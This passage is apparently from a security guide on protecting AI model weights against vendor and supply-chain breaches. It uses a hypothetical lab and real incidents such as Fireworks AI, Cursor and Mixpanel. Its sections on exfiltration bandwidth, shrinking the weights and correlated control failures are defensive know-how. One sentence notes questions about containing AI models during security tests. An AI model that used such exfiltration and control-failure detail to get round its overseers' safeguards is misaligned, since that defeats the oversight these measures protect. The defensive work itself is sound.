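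After its breach, LiteLLM had to check its last 20 versions by hand and have another firm, Veria Labs, review them, according to Dholakia and Jaff. If each version had come with trustworthy provenance, a record of how it was built, customers could have done much of this checking automatically. But provenance doesn't show that the source code is harmless. RAND describes how, in 2018, someone added malicious code to a popular npm package as a dependency, a separate package that it loads. People downloaded the popular package 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed. An accurate build record would have listed the dependency but not shown that it was malicious.

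*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that developers apply similar checks to models by signing each training checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage of training. A lab that trains or stores models on a vendor's machines could use the signatures to detect tampering, although they don't stop anyone from copying the weights.

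NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the most complete public guidance on managing suppliers, Special Publication 800-161. It advises organisations to identify critical suppliers, write security requirements into contracts, extend those requirements to the suppliers' own suppliers and keep monitoring suppliers after the purchase. The guidance is for buyers, so a vendor's claim to "follow NIST" means little unless the vendor says which publication it follows and who checked.

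### RAND's requirements at each security level

RAND requires more of vendors as the expected attacker becomes more capable, and each level includes all the requirements of the lower levels. The right-hand column of the table below applies these requirements to Tern's endpoint agent.

| Level | RAND's requirement | What Tern would do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Review the reputation of software before using it | Look up the vendor's past breaches and how it handled them |
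| SL2 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers | Read the audit reports, question the vendor and record the decision |
| SL3 | Keep an inventory of software, and require supply-chain security equal to the organisation's own | Get evidence that the vendor could probably stop a crime syndicate or a dishonest employee |
| SL4 | Use only software that meets SLSA Level 3, and run only approved applications | Check the build record before installing each version |
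| SL5 | Use software and hardware only from internal teams or extremely reliable sources | Build the agent itself, find an exceptional vendor or do without |

The biggest step for vendors comes at SL3, where RAND specifies that "supply chain security is commensurate with the organization's security". A lab that can resist a crime syndicate would then need vendors that can do the same, and an audit report can't establish that. RAND applies this requirement to the whole supply chain, including air conditioning. It cites the retailer Target, where intruders entered the network through the heating and cooling system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

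SL4 may be even harder to meet, because many commercial vendors don't give customers SLSA Level 3 records. A lab may have to make provenance a condition of its next contract and then wait for the vendor to rebuild its release process. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for slow measures when an organisation needs to climb several levels within a few years. Vendor requirements fit that exception because they can take so long to put in place.

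RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level, particularly about measures that would slow people's work. RAND says its lists are not a compliance standard. Tern can therefore treat "equal to our own security" as the aim for vendors that could open a path to the weights, and accept less from a vendor that can access only a public website.

### What labs' policies and the law require

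Public policies and laws say much more about protecting weights than about choosing vendors.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a set of safeguards for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The scaling policy in force at the time required Anthropic to secure the chain of systems and software used to develop its models so that it used only trusted code and hardware. The expected measures included a software inventory, supply-chain security and careful hardware purchasing. Anthropic's report on the activation concentrates on internal controls, such as two-person approval for access to model weights and a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers. These controls limit what a breached vendor can do but don't specify what a vendor must prove.

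Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with one built around published security roadmaps and risk reports, which are now the place to look for its plans. Anthropic does not appear to have published a standard for accepting an identity or endpoint vendor.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework includes secure development and the supply chain among its security controls for highly capable models, but sets no minimum standard for vendors. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Meeting SL3 or SL4 would mean meeting RAND's demanding vendor requirements, although the framework doesn't spell them out.

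The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its security chapter, they should name the attackers they intend to stop and adopt measures such as strong access management and encryption of unreleased weights. The chapter appears to have no separate duty to vet vendors, but developers should submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it, which is difficult if the vendor has the logs and won't share them.

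California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. An outsider could do either through a breached vendor, but the law doesn't specifically require developers to vet vendors.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that handles personal data for another company to report a breach to that company "without undue delay". The regulation sets no deadline in hours for this notice, and it doesn't cover a stolen key unless personal data is involved. A lab that wants notice within hours therefore has to put that in its contract with the vendor.

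### OpenAI and Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used its website for API customers. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and copied customer data. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and that it shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

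The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. It didn't include passwords, API keys, session tokens or conversations with models, so the main danger was that someone would use the data to deceive the people affected. In December OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website.

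OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using the company. It also announced wider security reviews of its vendors and higher requirements for all of them, but did not say what the new requirements were. Removing Mixpanel was relatively easy because logging in doesn't depend on an analytics service. A lab can't drop its identity provider as quickly, so it needs a working replacement ready before it can use an exit clause with that vendor.

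The Mixpanel breach suggests two contract terms. The vendor should deliver the affected records within a fixed time of discovering a breach, because the lab can't warn the right people without them. OpenAI received them 16 days after Mixpanel discovered the intrusion. The vendor should also collect as little data as possible, because ending the contract later doesn't retrieve data that has already been copied. An analytics service can usually count visits with a random identifier, and leaving out names and email addresses would have made the stolen data much less useful for deceiving people.

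### Fireworks AI and the keys it held

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies, so customers give it data, access keys and sometimes their own models. On 6 October 2026 it found that an intruder was using its internal credentials. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports that the intruder obtained datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to a limited number of customers. Nothing published suggests that these were frontier models, but the case shows that an infrastructure vendor may hold a customer's weights, so an attacker could take them without entering the customer's systems.

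On 24 October an attacker reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud company that hosted them. Uber, Notion and the coding-tool maker Cursor each traced a breach of its own systems to Fireworks. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three breaches.

Uber had built a separate storage area for Fireworks. On 7 October an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of thousands of drivers' licences from it. Uber had alerts on the storage area, but ITPro reports that none went off. Uber said this was because the attacker had valid credentials and used data flows made possible by the compromise of the vendor's system. The separation did limit the breach, since the credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems.

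Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area containing records of coding sessions, some of which still contained passwords and keys. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes how an attacker used these credentials to enter Cursor's online business tools and found more credentials there. On 29 October, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours.

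Up to 5,000 users received the tampered Claude Code extension, which tried to give the attacker remote access. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* reports Cursor's statement that an important step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. A key that could only read data had led, through several other credentials, to this attempt to run code on users' computers.

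The table shows what common limits on keys might have changed. These are inferences from the companies' accounts.

| Limit | Uber | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| The key opens only one storage area | In place, and protected Uber's other systems | Apparently in place, but the storage area contained other credentials |
| The key works only from the vendor's network | Might have failed, because the data flows the attacker used depended on the compromise of the vendor's own system | Would have helped unless the attacker was working from inside Fireworks |
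| The key expires after an hour | Would have helped only if the attacker couldn't get a new one | The same |
| The lab deletes shared data after 30 days | Might have reduced the number of licences exposed | Would probably have removed most of the records, which dated from 2025 |

Network limits and short expiry are still worth having because they defeat someone who copies a key and uses it elsewhere or later. They work less well against an intruder inside the vendor. In that case, the lab has to rely on limiting how much data the vendor can reach, how much it can read in a day and what that data contains. Tern could scan files for passwords before sharing them and block any key that reads far more than usual. It could also leave a fake password in the shared storage and raise an alarm if anyone tries it. RAND includes such traps in its measures for SL3.

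Fireworks notified affected customers between 7 and 9 October, which was quick by the standards of past vendor breaches. But the attacker had already taken Uber's data by the time Uber heard on 9 October. Even with a promise of notice within 24 hours, the warning might have come too late. Tern could give each vendor an automatic way to cancel its own keys as soon as the vendor suspects a problem. An intruder who gained access to this mechanism could, at worst, interrupt the service.

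The first notice was also incomplete. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes Fireworks' early statement that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. It also quotes an update, issued a month after the first notice, in which Fireworks reported such evidence for some accounts. A vendor can honestly say "no evidence" before it has looked at all the logs, so a contract should require it to say what it has not yet examined.

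### Deciding whether to grant a power

Tern can use the following procedure for any vendor that would receive one of the four powers.

1. The security team writes down the worst thing an intruder could do with the power, assuming complete control of the vendor.
2. It removes every permission that the product doesn't need for the job.
3. It collects evidence about the systems that will exercise the power, including the vendor's support and build systems.
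4. It tests the power in a trial account.
5. If the vendor passes and signs the terms, Tern grants the power for a year and names an employee who can switch it off.

For a vendor that holds only records, the third step might take an hour with a SOC 2 report. For an identity provider or endpoint vendor, Tern should ask for an architecture review, recent reports from independent testers and evidence of how the vendor builds its software. A buyer can also base questions on the repairs that a breached company makes. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that Fireworks removed unnecessary high-level privileges, tightened its controls on creating credentials and improved its logging. A buyer can ask any vendor when it last did each of these.

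The trial in step four can include simple tests. Tern can use the vendor's key from a network that isn't on the approved list and confirm that it fails. It can cancel the key and time how long access continues. It can also open a test file in the support system in several ways and check that each one leaves a log entry, since Okta and 1Password both missed an intruder who opened files by an unexpected route. With the vendor's permission, a Tern employee can phone the vendor's support desk, pose as a locked-out administrator and see what the staff will reset.

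Tern should refuse the power in any of these cases:

- A breach of the vendor alone would let someone copy the weights, with no further check under Tern's own control.
- One credential opens every customer's account.
- The vendor's staff can use the power without Tern's approval and without leaving a record that Tern can see.
- Tern can't switch the power off without the vendor's help.
- The vendor won't identify the other companies that could use the power.

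Buyers shouldn't automatically reject a vendor over a past breach. Doing so would rule out many of the largest identity and security vendors and favour companies that found no intruders because they never looked. The vendor's response to the breach is better evidence, including how soon it told customers and whether it corrected its mistakes. Buyers should also avoid questionnaires that combine all the answers into one score. RAND warns that investment against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, so excellent encryption won't protect a buyer if the vendor's support desk resets logins for anyone who phones.

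Sometimes the lab will need a product that fails one of these tests. Tern could then grant the power for three months if an executive signs off and Tern adds a control of its own. Tern should make no exceptions to the first ground for refusal, a direct path to the weights.

### Model contract terms

The terms below are a starting point for a lawyer to adapt. They suit a vendor that can vouch for identities, run code, hold secrets or sign software for the lab.

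| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| First notice | The vendor will phone and email the lab's security contact within 4 hours of suspecting misuse of anything that can reach the lab's systems, and within 24 hours of suspecting any other access to the lab's data. |
| Updates | The vendor will report every 24 hours until the lab agrees to stop. Each report will say what the vendor has not yet examined and correct any earlier error. |
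| Affected data | The vendor will give the lab a copy or exact list of its affected data within 72 hours of the first notice, and add to it as the investigation continues. |
| Logs | The vendor will continuously send the lab a record of every action on its account, including actions by the vendor's staff, and keep its own copy for 12 months. |
| Keys | The vendor will use the lab's keys only for the listed purpose and from the listed networks. The lab may cancel them at any time. |
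| Fourth parties | The vendor will list every company that can access the lab's data, change the product's code or run its servers. It will give 60 days' notice of additions and place the same notice duties on them. |
| Testing | The lab may test the service once a year and after any serious breach. The vendor will fix critical flaws by an agreed date. |
| Exit | The lab may suspend the service immediately and leave without penalty after a serious breach. The vendor will export the lab's settings in a usable format, support the move for six months and delete the lab's data within 30 days of its end. |

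The notice term applies as soon as a vendor suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks. This will produce false alarms, as vendors may object, so a lab that signs the term needs staff who can handle an uncertain warning at night without immediately shutting down its logins. The 24-hour limit seems achievable. Braintrust, another vendor that held customers' keys to AI services, discovered a break-in on 4 May and emailed customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek. The email included signs of the intrusion to look for and steps to take. The four-hour limit will probably work only for vendors with security staff on duty around the clock.

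The fourth-party term deliberately covers more companies than a privacy list would. It includes the company that hosts the vendor's development machines, which was the route into Fireworks on 24 October, even if that company handles no personal data. Vendors may not know who wrote every code library they use, so a software inventory can cover those. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that responsibility is hard to assign when many companies help build and run an AI system. Passing the notice duty down the chain at least gives each company someone it must notify.

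Tern can't rely on compensation to cover a breach, because vendors often limit what they will pay to about a year's fees. If Tern pays an endpoint vendor $500,000 a year, it could recover about that much, which is less than 1% of the $78 million reported as the training cost of GPT-4. A higher limit would be worth asking for mainly because it gives the vendor a reason to protect the power it holds over Tern's systems.

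A large cloud or identity company may refuse to change its standard contract, particularly for a young lab. Tern should then ask first for log access and the right to cancel keys, since both help during an attack. If the vendor refuses those too, Tern can still reduce the permissions it grants so that a late or incomplete warning does less harm.

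## Building second checks that do not fail together

Good contract terms can get a lab an earlier warning, but they don't stop an intruder who already controls the vendor. For that, the lab needs another check that the vendor can't switch off. Engineers call this duplication redundancy. It can keep a lab working when a vendor fails or keep it secure when an attacker breaches one, but a measure that helps with one of these aims can make the other harder to achieve.

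### Staying in operation and staying secure

Suppose Tern buys a second identity provider. Tern could then let staff log in through either provider or require both for every login. The table assumes, for illustration, that each provider has an outage on 1% of days and a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and that the providers fail independently.

| Arrangement | Days when staff can't log in | Yearly chance that an attacker can log in as staff |
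|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 4% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |

A spare provider almost eliminates lockouts but doubles the chance of a forged login, because breaching either company is enough. The intruder at 1Password tried to exploit such a spare by activating a link to a second identity provider. Requiring both providers makes a forged login very unlikely, but an outage at either one locks everyone out.

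Requiring any two of three providers protects against both outages and compromise better than relying on one. Few employees would put up with three login systems to read their email, but the same rule works well for approvals. If any two of six authorised people can approve a job that uses the weights, work can continue when one of them is ill, and a dishonest approver can't steal anything alone.

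Tern can choose differently for each system. For office tools, it could keep a spare provider switched off except during an outage. Staff would wait longer to get back in, but as long as only Tern can turn the spare on, an intruder at that provider couldn't use it to reach the tools while it was off. For the weights, Tern should require both checks, because a day's delay would do much less harm than a theft.

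### The effect of a shared vendor

Suppose an attacker has to pass two checks to reach the weights, and each check fails 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

Now suppose both checks rely on one vendor, and there is a 2% chance that the attacker has breached it and can defeat both. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats several protections at once. The attacker gets through if the vendor has been breached, or if it hasn't and both checks fail anyway:

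P(both fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2%

The shared vendor makes the checks nine times as likely to fail together. Improving each check barely helps. If Tern cuts each check's failure rate from 5% to 1%, the combined failure rate falls only to 2.01%. Adding a third check that relies on the same vendor gives the same figure.

Giving each check its own vendor works much better. Each check then fails 6.9% of the time, because its vendor is breached or because the check fails by itself. Both fail 0.48% of the time, less than a quarter of the rate with a shared vendor, even though Tern now depends on two vendors that attackers might breach.

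RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because capable attackers are likely to know of flaws unknown to the defenders. The next table applies the same assumptions to two, four and eight layers.

| Security level | Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with one shared vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 45 |
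| SL4 | 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 50 |
| SL5 | 8 | 1 in 25.6 billion | 1 in 50 |

If the layers share a vendor, going from two to eight adds almost no protection. The figure of 1 in 25.6 billion isn't believable for a real system, because layers nearly always have something in common, even if it's only the people who built them.

The two checks also face the same attackers. Suppose nine attackers in ten are amateurs who never get past either check, and the tenth is an expert who gets past each one half the time, independently. Each check fails against 5% of attackers on average. Both fail against 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% that comes from multiplying the averages, because the expert causes every failure. A lab that expects expert attackers should estimate how each check would perform against them rather than against the average attacker.

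### Testing whether checks are independent

RAND defines an independent layer as one that the security team believes would hold even if every other layer were completely undermined. Reviewers should test each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. This standard is strict, since a lab with four layers would fail even if three held, but it prevents strong layers from masking a weak one.

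Before paying for such a test, a lab can compare its checks on paper by asking four questions about each pair:

- **Vendor:** Does one company make, host or sign both checks, or supply an important part of both?
- **Administrator:** Can one account change both?
- **Update channel:** Could one update alter both?
- **Recovery process:** Could one deceived help-desk worker let someone around both?

If any answer is yes, the lab should count the pair as one layer against that kind of failure. Tern might have thought the design in the table had four layers.

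| Check | Vendor | Administrators' login | Source of updates | Who restores lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's login | Identity provider | Identity provider | Identity provider | Help desk |
| Colleague's approval | Maker of the approval tool | Identity provider | Maker of the approval tool | Help desk |
| Storage encryption key | Cloud host | Identity provider | Cloud host | Cloud team |
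| Egress limit | Maker of the network equipment | Identity provider | Maker of the network equipment | Network team |

Four companies supply Tern's checks, but together they provide only one layer of protection against a breach of the identity provider. An attacker who can forge administrators' logins could approve their own request, release the encryption key and raise the egress limit. The help desk is another weak point, because an impostor who persuades it to reset two employees' logins could make a request as one and approve it as the other.

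Tern can fix this without four new vendors by taking the administrators of the approval tool, encryption key and egress limit off single sign-on, and by making each group register replacements for lost hardware keys in person.

### A design for access to the weights

A better design makes the theft of weights depend on several failures that have little in common. At Tern, a researcher who wants to fine-tune a model could go through these steps:

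1. She logs in to a small access system that Tern runs, using a hardware key that she registered in person. The system keeps its own list of users and ignores login statements from the workforce identity provider.
2. She submits a request that names the model, the exact program she wants to run and how much output she needs.
3. A colleague approves the request with a different brand of hardware key, on a computer with a different vendor's endpoint agent.
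4. A key server that Tern owns checks both signatures. It also checks that the processor assigned to the job is running the approved program.
5. The key server releases the decryption key to that processor, which runs the job and sends the results over a link with limited capacity.

The separate login is the easiest part. Because a FIDO login server stores only public keys, Tern can run one without having to guard a new set of passwords. Tern still has to patch the server and protect the user list, because an intruder who adds a user to the list can log in as that user without forging anyone's login.

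Multi-party authorization fails if people can go around it. RAND warns against features that let someone force a change through, and against other routes such as opening the files directly. At SL4, it also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving any change to the code that handles the weights. The delay prevents an attacker who controls several employees' computers from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight.

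An administrator who controls the approval software might still be able to skip the approval step. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the non-profit SL5 Task Force (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), suggests splitting a secret between the approvers as one way to enforce that step. Neither person's part is useful alone, so the approval software can't release the weights by itself.

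Encryption keys held by the lab protect its stored model weights from the cloud host. If the host keeps both the weights and the key, an intruder there may be able to get both. Keeping the key on Tern's own server prevents this until a job starts, when the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them. Someone who controls the machine could then try to copy them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights at that stage. The processor sets aside memory that other software on the machine can't read, and signs a statement identifying the program that will run there. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, although it wasn't ready for production use on AI processors in mid-2024.

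In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial products don't claim to withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to smuggle the weights out, even if each is harmless alone. One remedy is to have the chip accept only approved sequences of operations.

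Confidential computing also makes the chip maker a more important vendor. Someone who stole the keys it uses to sign statements might be able to imitate a genuine processor and receive Tern's decryption key. The next table shows what might fail and what should still work after a breach of each vendor.

| Breached vendor | What might fail | What should still protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce identity provider | None of the steps above | All of them |
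| One endpoint vendor | The researcher's login or the colleague's approval | The other person's signature, the program check and the egress limit |
| Maker of one brand of hardware key | One person's signature | The other person's signature, the program check and the egress limit |
| Cloud host | Access controls on the stored file, and any egress limit the host runs | The key server and confidential computing |
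| Processor maker | The program check and memory protection | Both signatures and the egress limit |

The cloud host's row is the weakest, because the same company may run the machines, the storage and the network. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't provide the isolation it wanted at SL4, though a more specialised service might. A lab that rents all its processors from one cloud company should at least keep the key server somewhere else.

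### How quickly the weights could leave

An egress limit takes advantage of the weights' size. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy observes in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or read them out over the phone, as they could with an idea. Two terabytes of weights (1.6 × 10¹³ bits) would take about 4.4 hours to leave at 1 gigabit per second and 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

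But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in only 4 bits. If Tern's 2-terabyte file uses 16 bits per weight, this would shrink it to 500 gigabytes. Many models are also divided into parts called experts, and a quarter of the weights, or 125 gigabytes, might be enough to provide dangerous abilities.

| Link speed | 2 TB | 500 GB | 125 GB |
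|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 5 years | 1.3 years |

At 10 Mbit/s, Tern might therefore have 28 hours to notice a theft instead of 18.5 days, and a theft that began on a Friday evening could be over before Monday. RAND advises labs to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of the file. Its example limit for SL4 is 5% of the file's size per year, or about 25 kilobits per second (kbit/s) for a 2-terabyte file.

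Such a low limit is hard to maintain while serving customers. If a token takes up about 4 bytes, a 10 Mbit/s link can carry roughly 300,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for one group of servers but too little for a product with hundreds of millions of users. If Tern ran 100 groups with 10 Mbit/s each, an attacker who controlled all of them could again use 1 Gbit/s and take the weights in 4.4 hours.

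Individual quotas have the same problem. For researchers at SL3, RAND suggests at most 50 accounts, each limited to 1 gigabyte of output a month. An attacker who could log in to all 50 could collect the 125-gigabyte version in about two and a half months. RAND also calls for a limit on total output, which would stop this if the attacker can't change that limit.

Anyone who controls the administrator's account can change a bandwidth limit set in a network device's software. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, for example a cable that can't carry more data. The cable has no login, update channel or help desk, so a breached vendor can't speed it up. Someone could still replace it or connect another one, so the lab has to guard the room and inspect the connections.

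RAND's experts debated these limits heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Part of the difficulty is that labs have good reasons to move whole models, such as opening a new data centre. RAND would allow these transfers only with approval from several people, including a senior executive.

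### What Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force describe

Anthropic has described part of such a design. Its ASL-3 protections of May 2025 had more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the model weights and what Anthropic called preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth. Its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company's network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed.

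By that account, the protection in 2025 still depended heavily on noticing the theft. Anthropic found that setting the bandwidth limits also improved its detection of attacks, because it had to learn how data left its systems. In a longer report, it acknowledged that its first implementation of the standard would almost certainly be imperfect. It designed the security controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It doesn't appear to have published which vendors support the approvals or who can change the bandwidth limits, so outsiders can't tell whether these controls would fail together.

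The SL5 Task Force is preparing for stronger attackers. Founded in March 2025, it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put that level into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on measures that take years to prepare:

- Systems that use protected weights sit in isolated enclaves, inside a larger network with no outside connections.
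- Only tested and signed programs run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively.
- Each enclave stays within one facility. Hardware limits its outgoing bandwidth, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.
- The lab writes its own version of a critical component if it can't accept the supplier's risk, and keeps the source code and tests so that it can maintain the component.
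- Network connections between facilities pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers.

The paired encryption devices follow a US National Security Agency principle called the Rule of Two. They come from different manufacturers, so an attacker who can defeat one must still defeat the other. This protects secrecy, but the connection stops working if either device fails. For continuity, the Task Force asks labs elsewhere in the draft to find several suppliers for critical parts so that they can replace one that fails.

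Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's warning that a mixture of technologies is more complicated to manage and may lead to mistakes. They also leave major questions open, including whether any long-distance network connection can be secure against a leading state, and whether labs could still train a model across several sites if they had to carry large data transfers by hand. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief are among the named contributors, but a contribution to the draft doesn't count as an endorsement of it.

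Official standards are at an early stage. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND SL3 standard and the Task Force's SL5 work at a workshop in July. That month it also issued the initial public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for security gaps and offers basic recommendations. A lab that starts now has to work from drafts, and the details will probably change before it finishes building.

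### Emergency accounts

A lab that depends on a login system also needs a way in when that system stops working. This is usually an emergency account, sometimes called a break-glass account, that bypasses the normal provider. In October 2021, a network fault made Facebook's services unreachable and disabled many of the internal tools its engineers used to fix outages. Strict security at the data centres slowed down the engineers who went there in person.

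An emergency account gives an attacker another route in. Suppose Tern protects a system with two checks from separate vendors, and there is a 0.48% chance that both fail together. If Tern adds an emergency account that bypasses both checks, and there is a 1% chance that someone misuses it, the total chance of a breach rises to about 1.5%, and the account becomes the most likely way in.

Tern can keep this risk down by limiting what the account does. An administrator in an emergency may need to restore logins, disconnect a vendor or restart a service, but rarely needs to copy the weights. These rules would suit an account for restoring logins:

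- The account can't read weights or approve access to them.
- Using it requires two hardware keys, which different people keep in separate safes.
- It works from a reserved laptop that doesn't run Tern's usual endpoint agent, so an update like CrowdStrike's in 2024 can't disable the laptop along with the others.
- Every use sets off an alarm that reaches people outside the administrators' team, by a route that doesn't depend on the identity provider.
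- Tern tests the account twice a year and replaces the keys when someone who holds one leaves.

The test should start with the identity provider disconnected. Otherwise Tern may discover during a real outage that nobody can open the document store that holds the instructions, or that the electronic lock on the room with the safe depends on single sign-on.

Emergency access to the weights is a harder decision. At SL5, RAND allows no alternative way to recover keys, so a lab that loses a key also loses the data protected by that key. RAND also puts secrecy ahead of availability at that level, even when a product is down. Ruling out key recovery removes a process that an impostor might exploit, but a lost key could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

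A lab working towards a lower level could accept some risk of theft to reduce the risk of loss. Tern might split a recovery key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it. It could then lose two parts without losing the model, and a thief with two parts would have nothing useful. The five holders should keep their parts offline, because if they all stored them in one vendor's password manager, a breach of that vendor would be enough to rebuild the key.

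### Building or buying

A lab can avoid an outside vendor by building a system itself, but the result isn't always more secure. RAND prefers standard products at SL1 and SL2. From SL3, it considers more in-house work worthwhile, as long as the lab builds on established technology. At SL5, it rules out ordinary commercial suppliers.

*An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) supports the case against relying on vendors. Opet, writing as chief information security officer of JPMorgan Chase, one of the world's largest buyers of software, argues that companies used to run software in many different environments, which limited how far any one breach could spread. Now that they use the same few online services, he says, an attack on one provider can quickly affect all its customers. JPMorgan had isolated some of its suppliers after incidents over the previous three years.

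Opet is also concerned about how these services connect to a company. He gives the example of an AI calendar assistant with permission to read corporate email. An attacker who breaches the assistant's maker can use this seemingly harmless permission to read the email too. He thinks such connections bypass the barriers companies used to keep between outside services and sensitive internal systems, and he urges companies to reject the connections until better designs are available.

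The letter gives no figures for how often this happens, and JPMorgan can put more pressure on suppliers than a young lab can. But Opet's alternatives don't all require a lab to write its own software. He recommends confidential computing, self-hosting, and "bring your own cloud", in which the vendor's product runs in the customer's cloud account. OpenAI, for example, self-hosts Ory's login software, though a lab that does this still relies on the vendor's updates.

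Google went further after hackers broke into its network in 2009, when it began building its own access system, BeyondCorp. The system checks both the user and the device before opening an internal application, so an attacker who breaches an outside identity company can't simply issue logins for Google's staff. Google has thousands of engineers who can maintain such a system, and it can spread the cost across its products and the security services it sells.

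In-house systems are not necessarily safer. Microsoft builds its own identity system, and Storm-0558 still obtained one of its signing keys. A smaller lab that built its own would have fewer people looking for mistakes, and the system might depend on two engineers who could leave. The lab would also lose what a vendor learns from attacks on thousands of other customers. An in-house system also contains outside code, so the lab would still have to list the suppliers of that code in its inventory.

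For most labs, the best choice is probably to buy the workforce identity provider and build or self-host a much smaller system to control access to the model weights. The small system may have only about a hundred users and a few kinds of request to handle, so a good team can review all the code that Tern writes for it. The two systems are also less likely to share a flaw than two products from one company or two systems written by the same engineers. If the lab can't staff the small system properly, buying a product from a different vendor is safer than running a system that nobody maintains.

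### Irregular and dependence across labs

A lab can separate its own checks carefully and still share a vendor with its competitors. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reports that incidents at the three companies involved one testing firm, Irregular, which assesses what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The incidents raised questions about how labs contain their models during security tests. Sharing a vendor doesn't prove that the vendor caused all three incidents, and Ofonagoro's report doesn't concern stolen weights.

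AI labs' combined dependence on a vendor such as Irregular can be larger than any one lab can see. Each lab may have vetted Irregular and reasonably chosen it, but if a shared testing method has a flaw, several labs may be exposed at once. An intruder at such a firm might also learn about weaknesses in several companies' models before their release.

The same firm has influenced the standards that labs use. Two of its executives contributed to the SL5 draft, and one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 study came from Pattern Labs, as Irregular was formerly called. This is partly because few people have the necessary experience. But if a lab hires Irregular to test its defences against RAND's levels, the testers may overlook a problem that the standard also omits.

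A lab can hire another firm to test the controls around its weights, give it a separate test environment, and withhold the earlier results until it has finished. Labs can also benefit from using the same specialist, because a firm that finds a problem at one lab can warn the others. Labs should make sure their contracts allow these warnings.

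## Responding when a vendor is breached

The first warning of a vendor breach may come from another customer, a news report or an odd entry in the lab's own logs, and it will usually be vague. Before anyone knows what happened, the lab has to decide how much of the vendor's access to cut. Cloudflare has described its response to two vendor breaches in unusual detail, including a mistake that let an attacker back in.

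### Cloudflare's intrusion of November 2023

When Okta told customers about the breach of its support system in October 2023, it also advised them to replace credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*. Cloudflare set out to replace thousands and missed four. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, list them:

- a token for the service Moveworks, which allowed remote access to Cloudflare's Atlassian software (its internal wiki, bug database and code store)
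- an account for the application Smartsheet, which had administrator rights in the bug database
- an account for the code store
- an account for an Amazon cloud environment that ran Cloudflare's app marketplace

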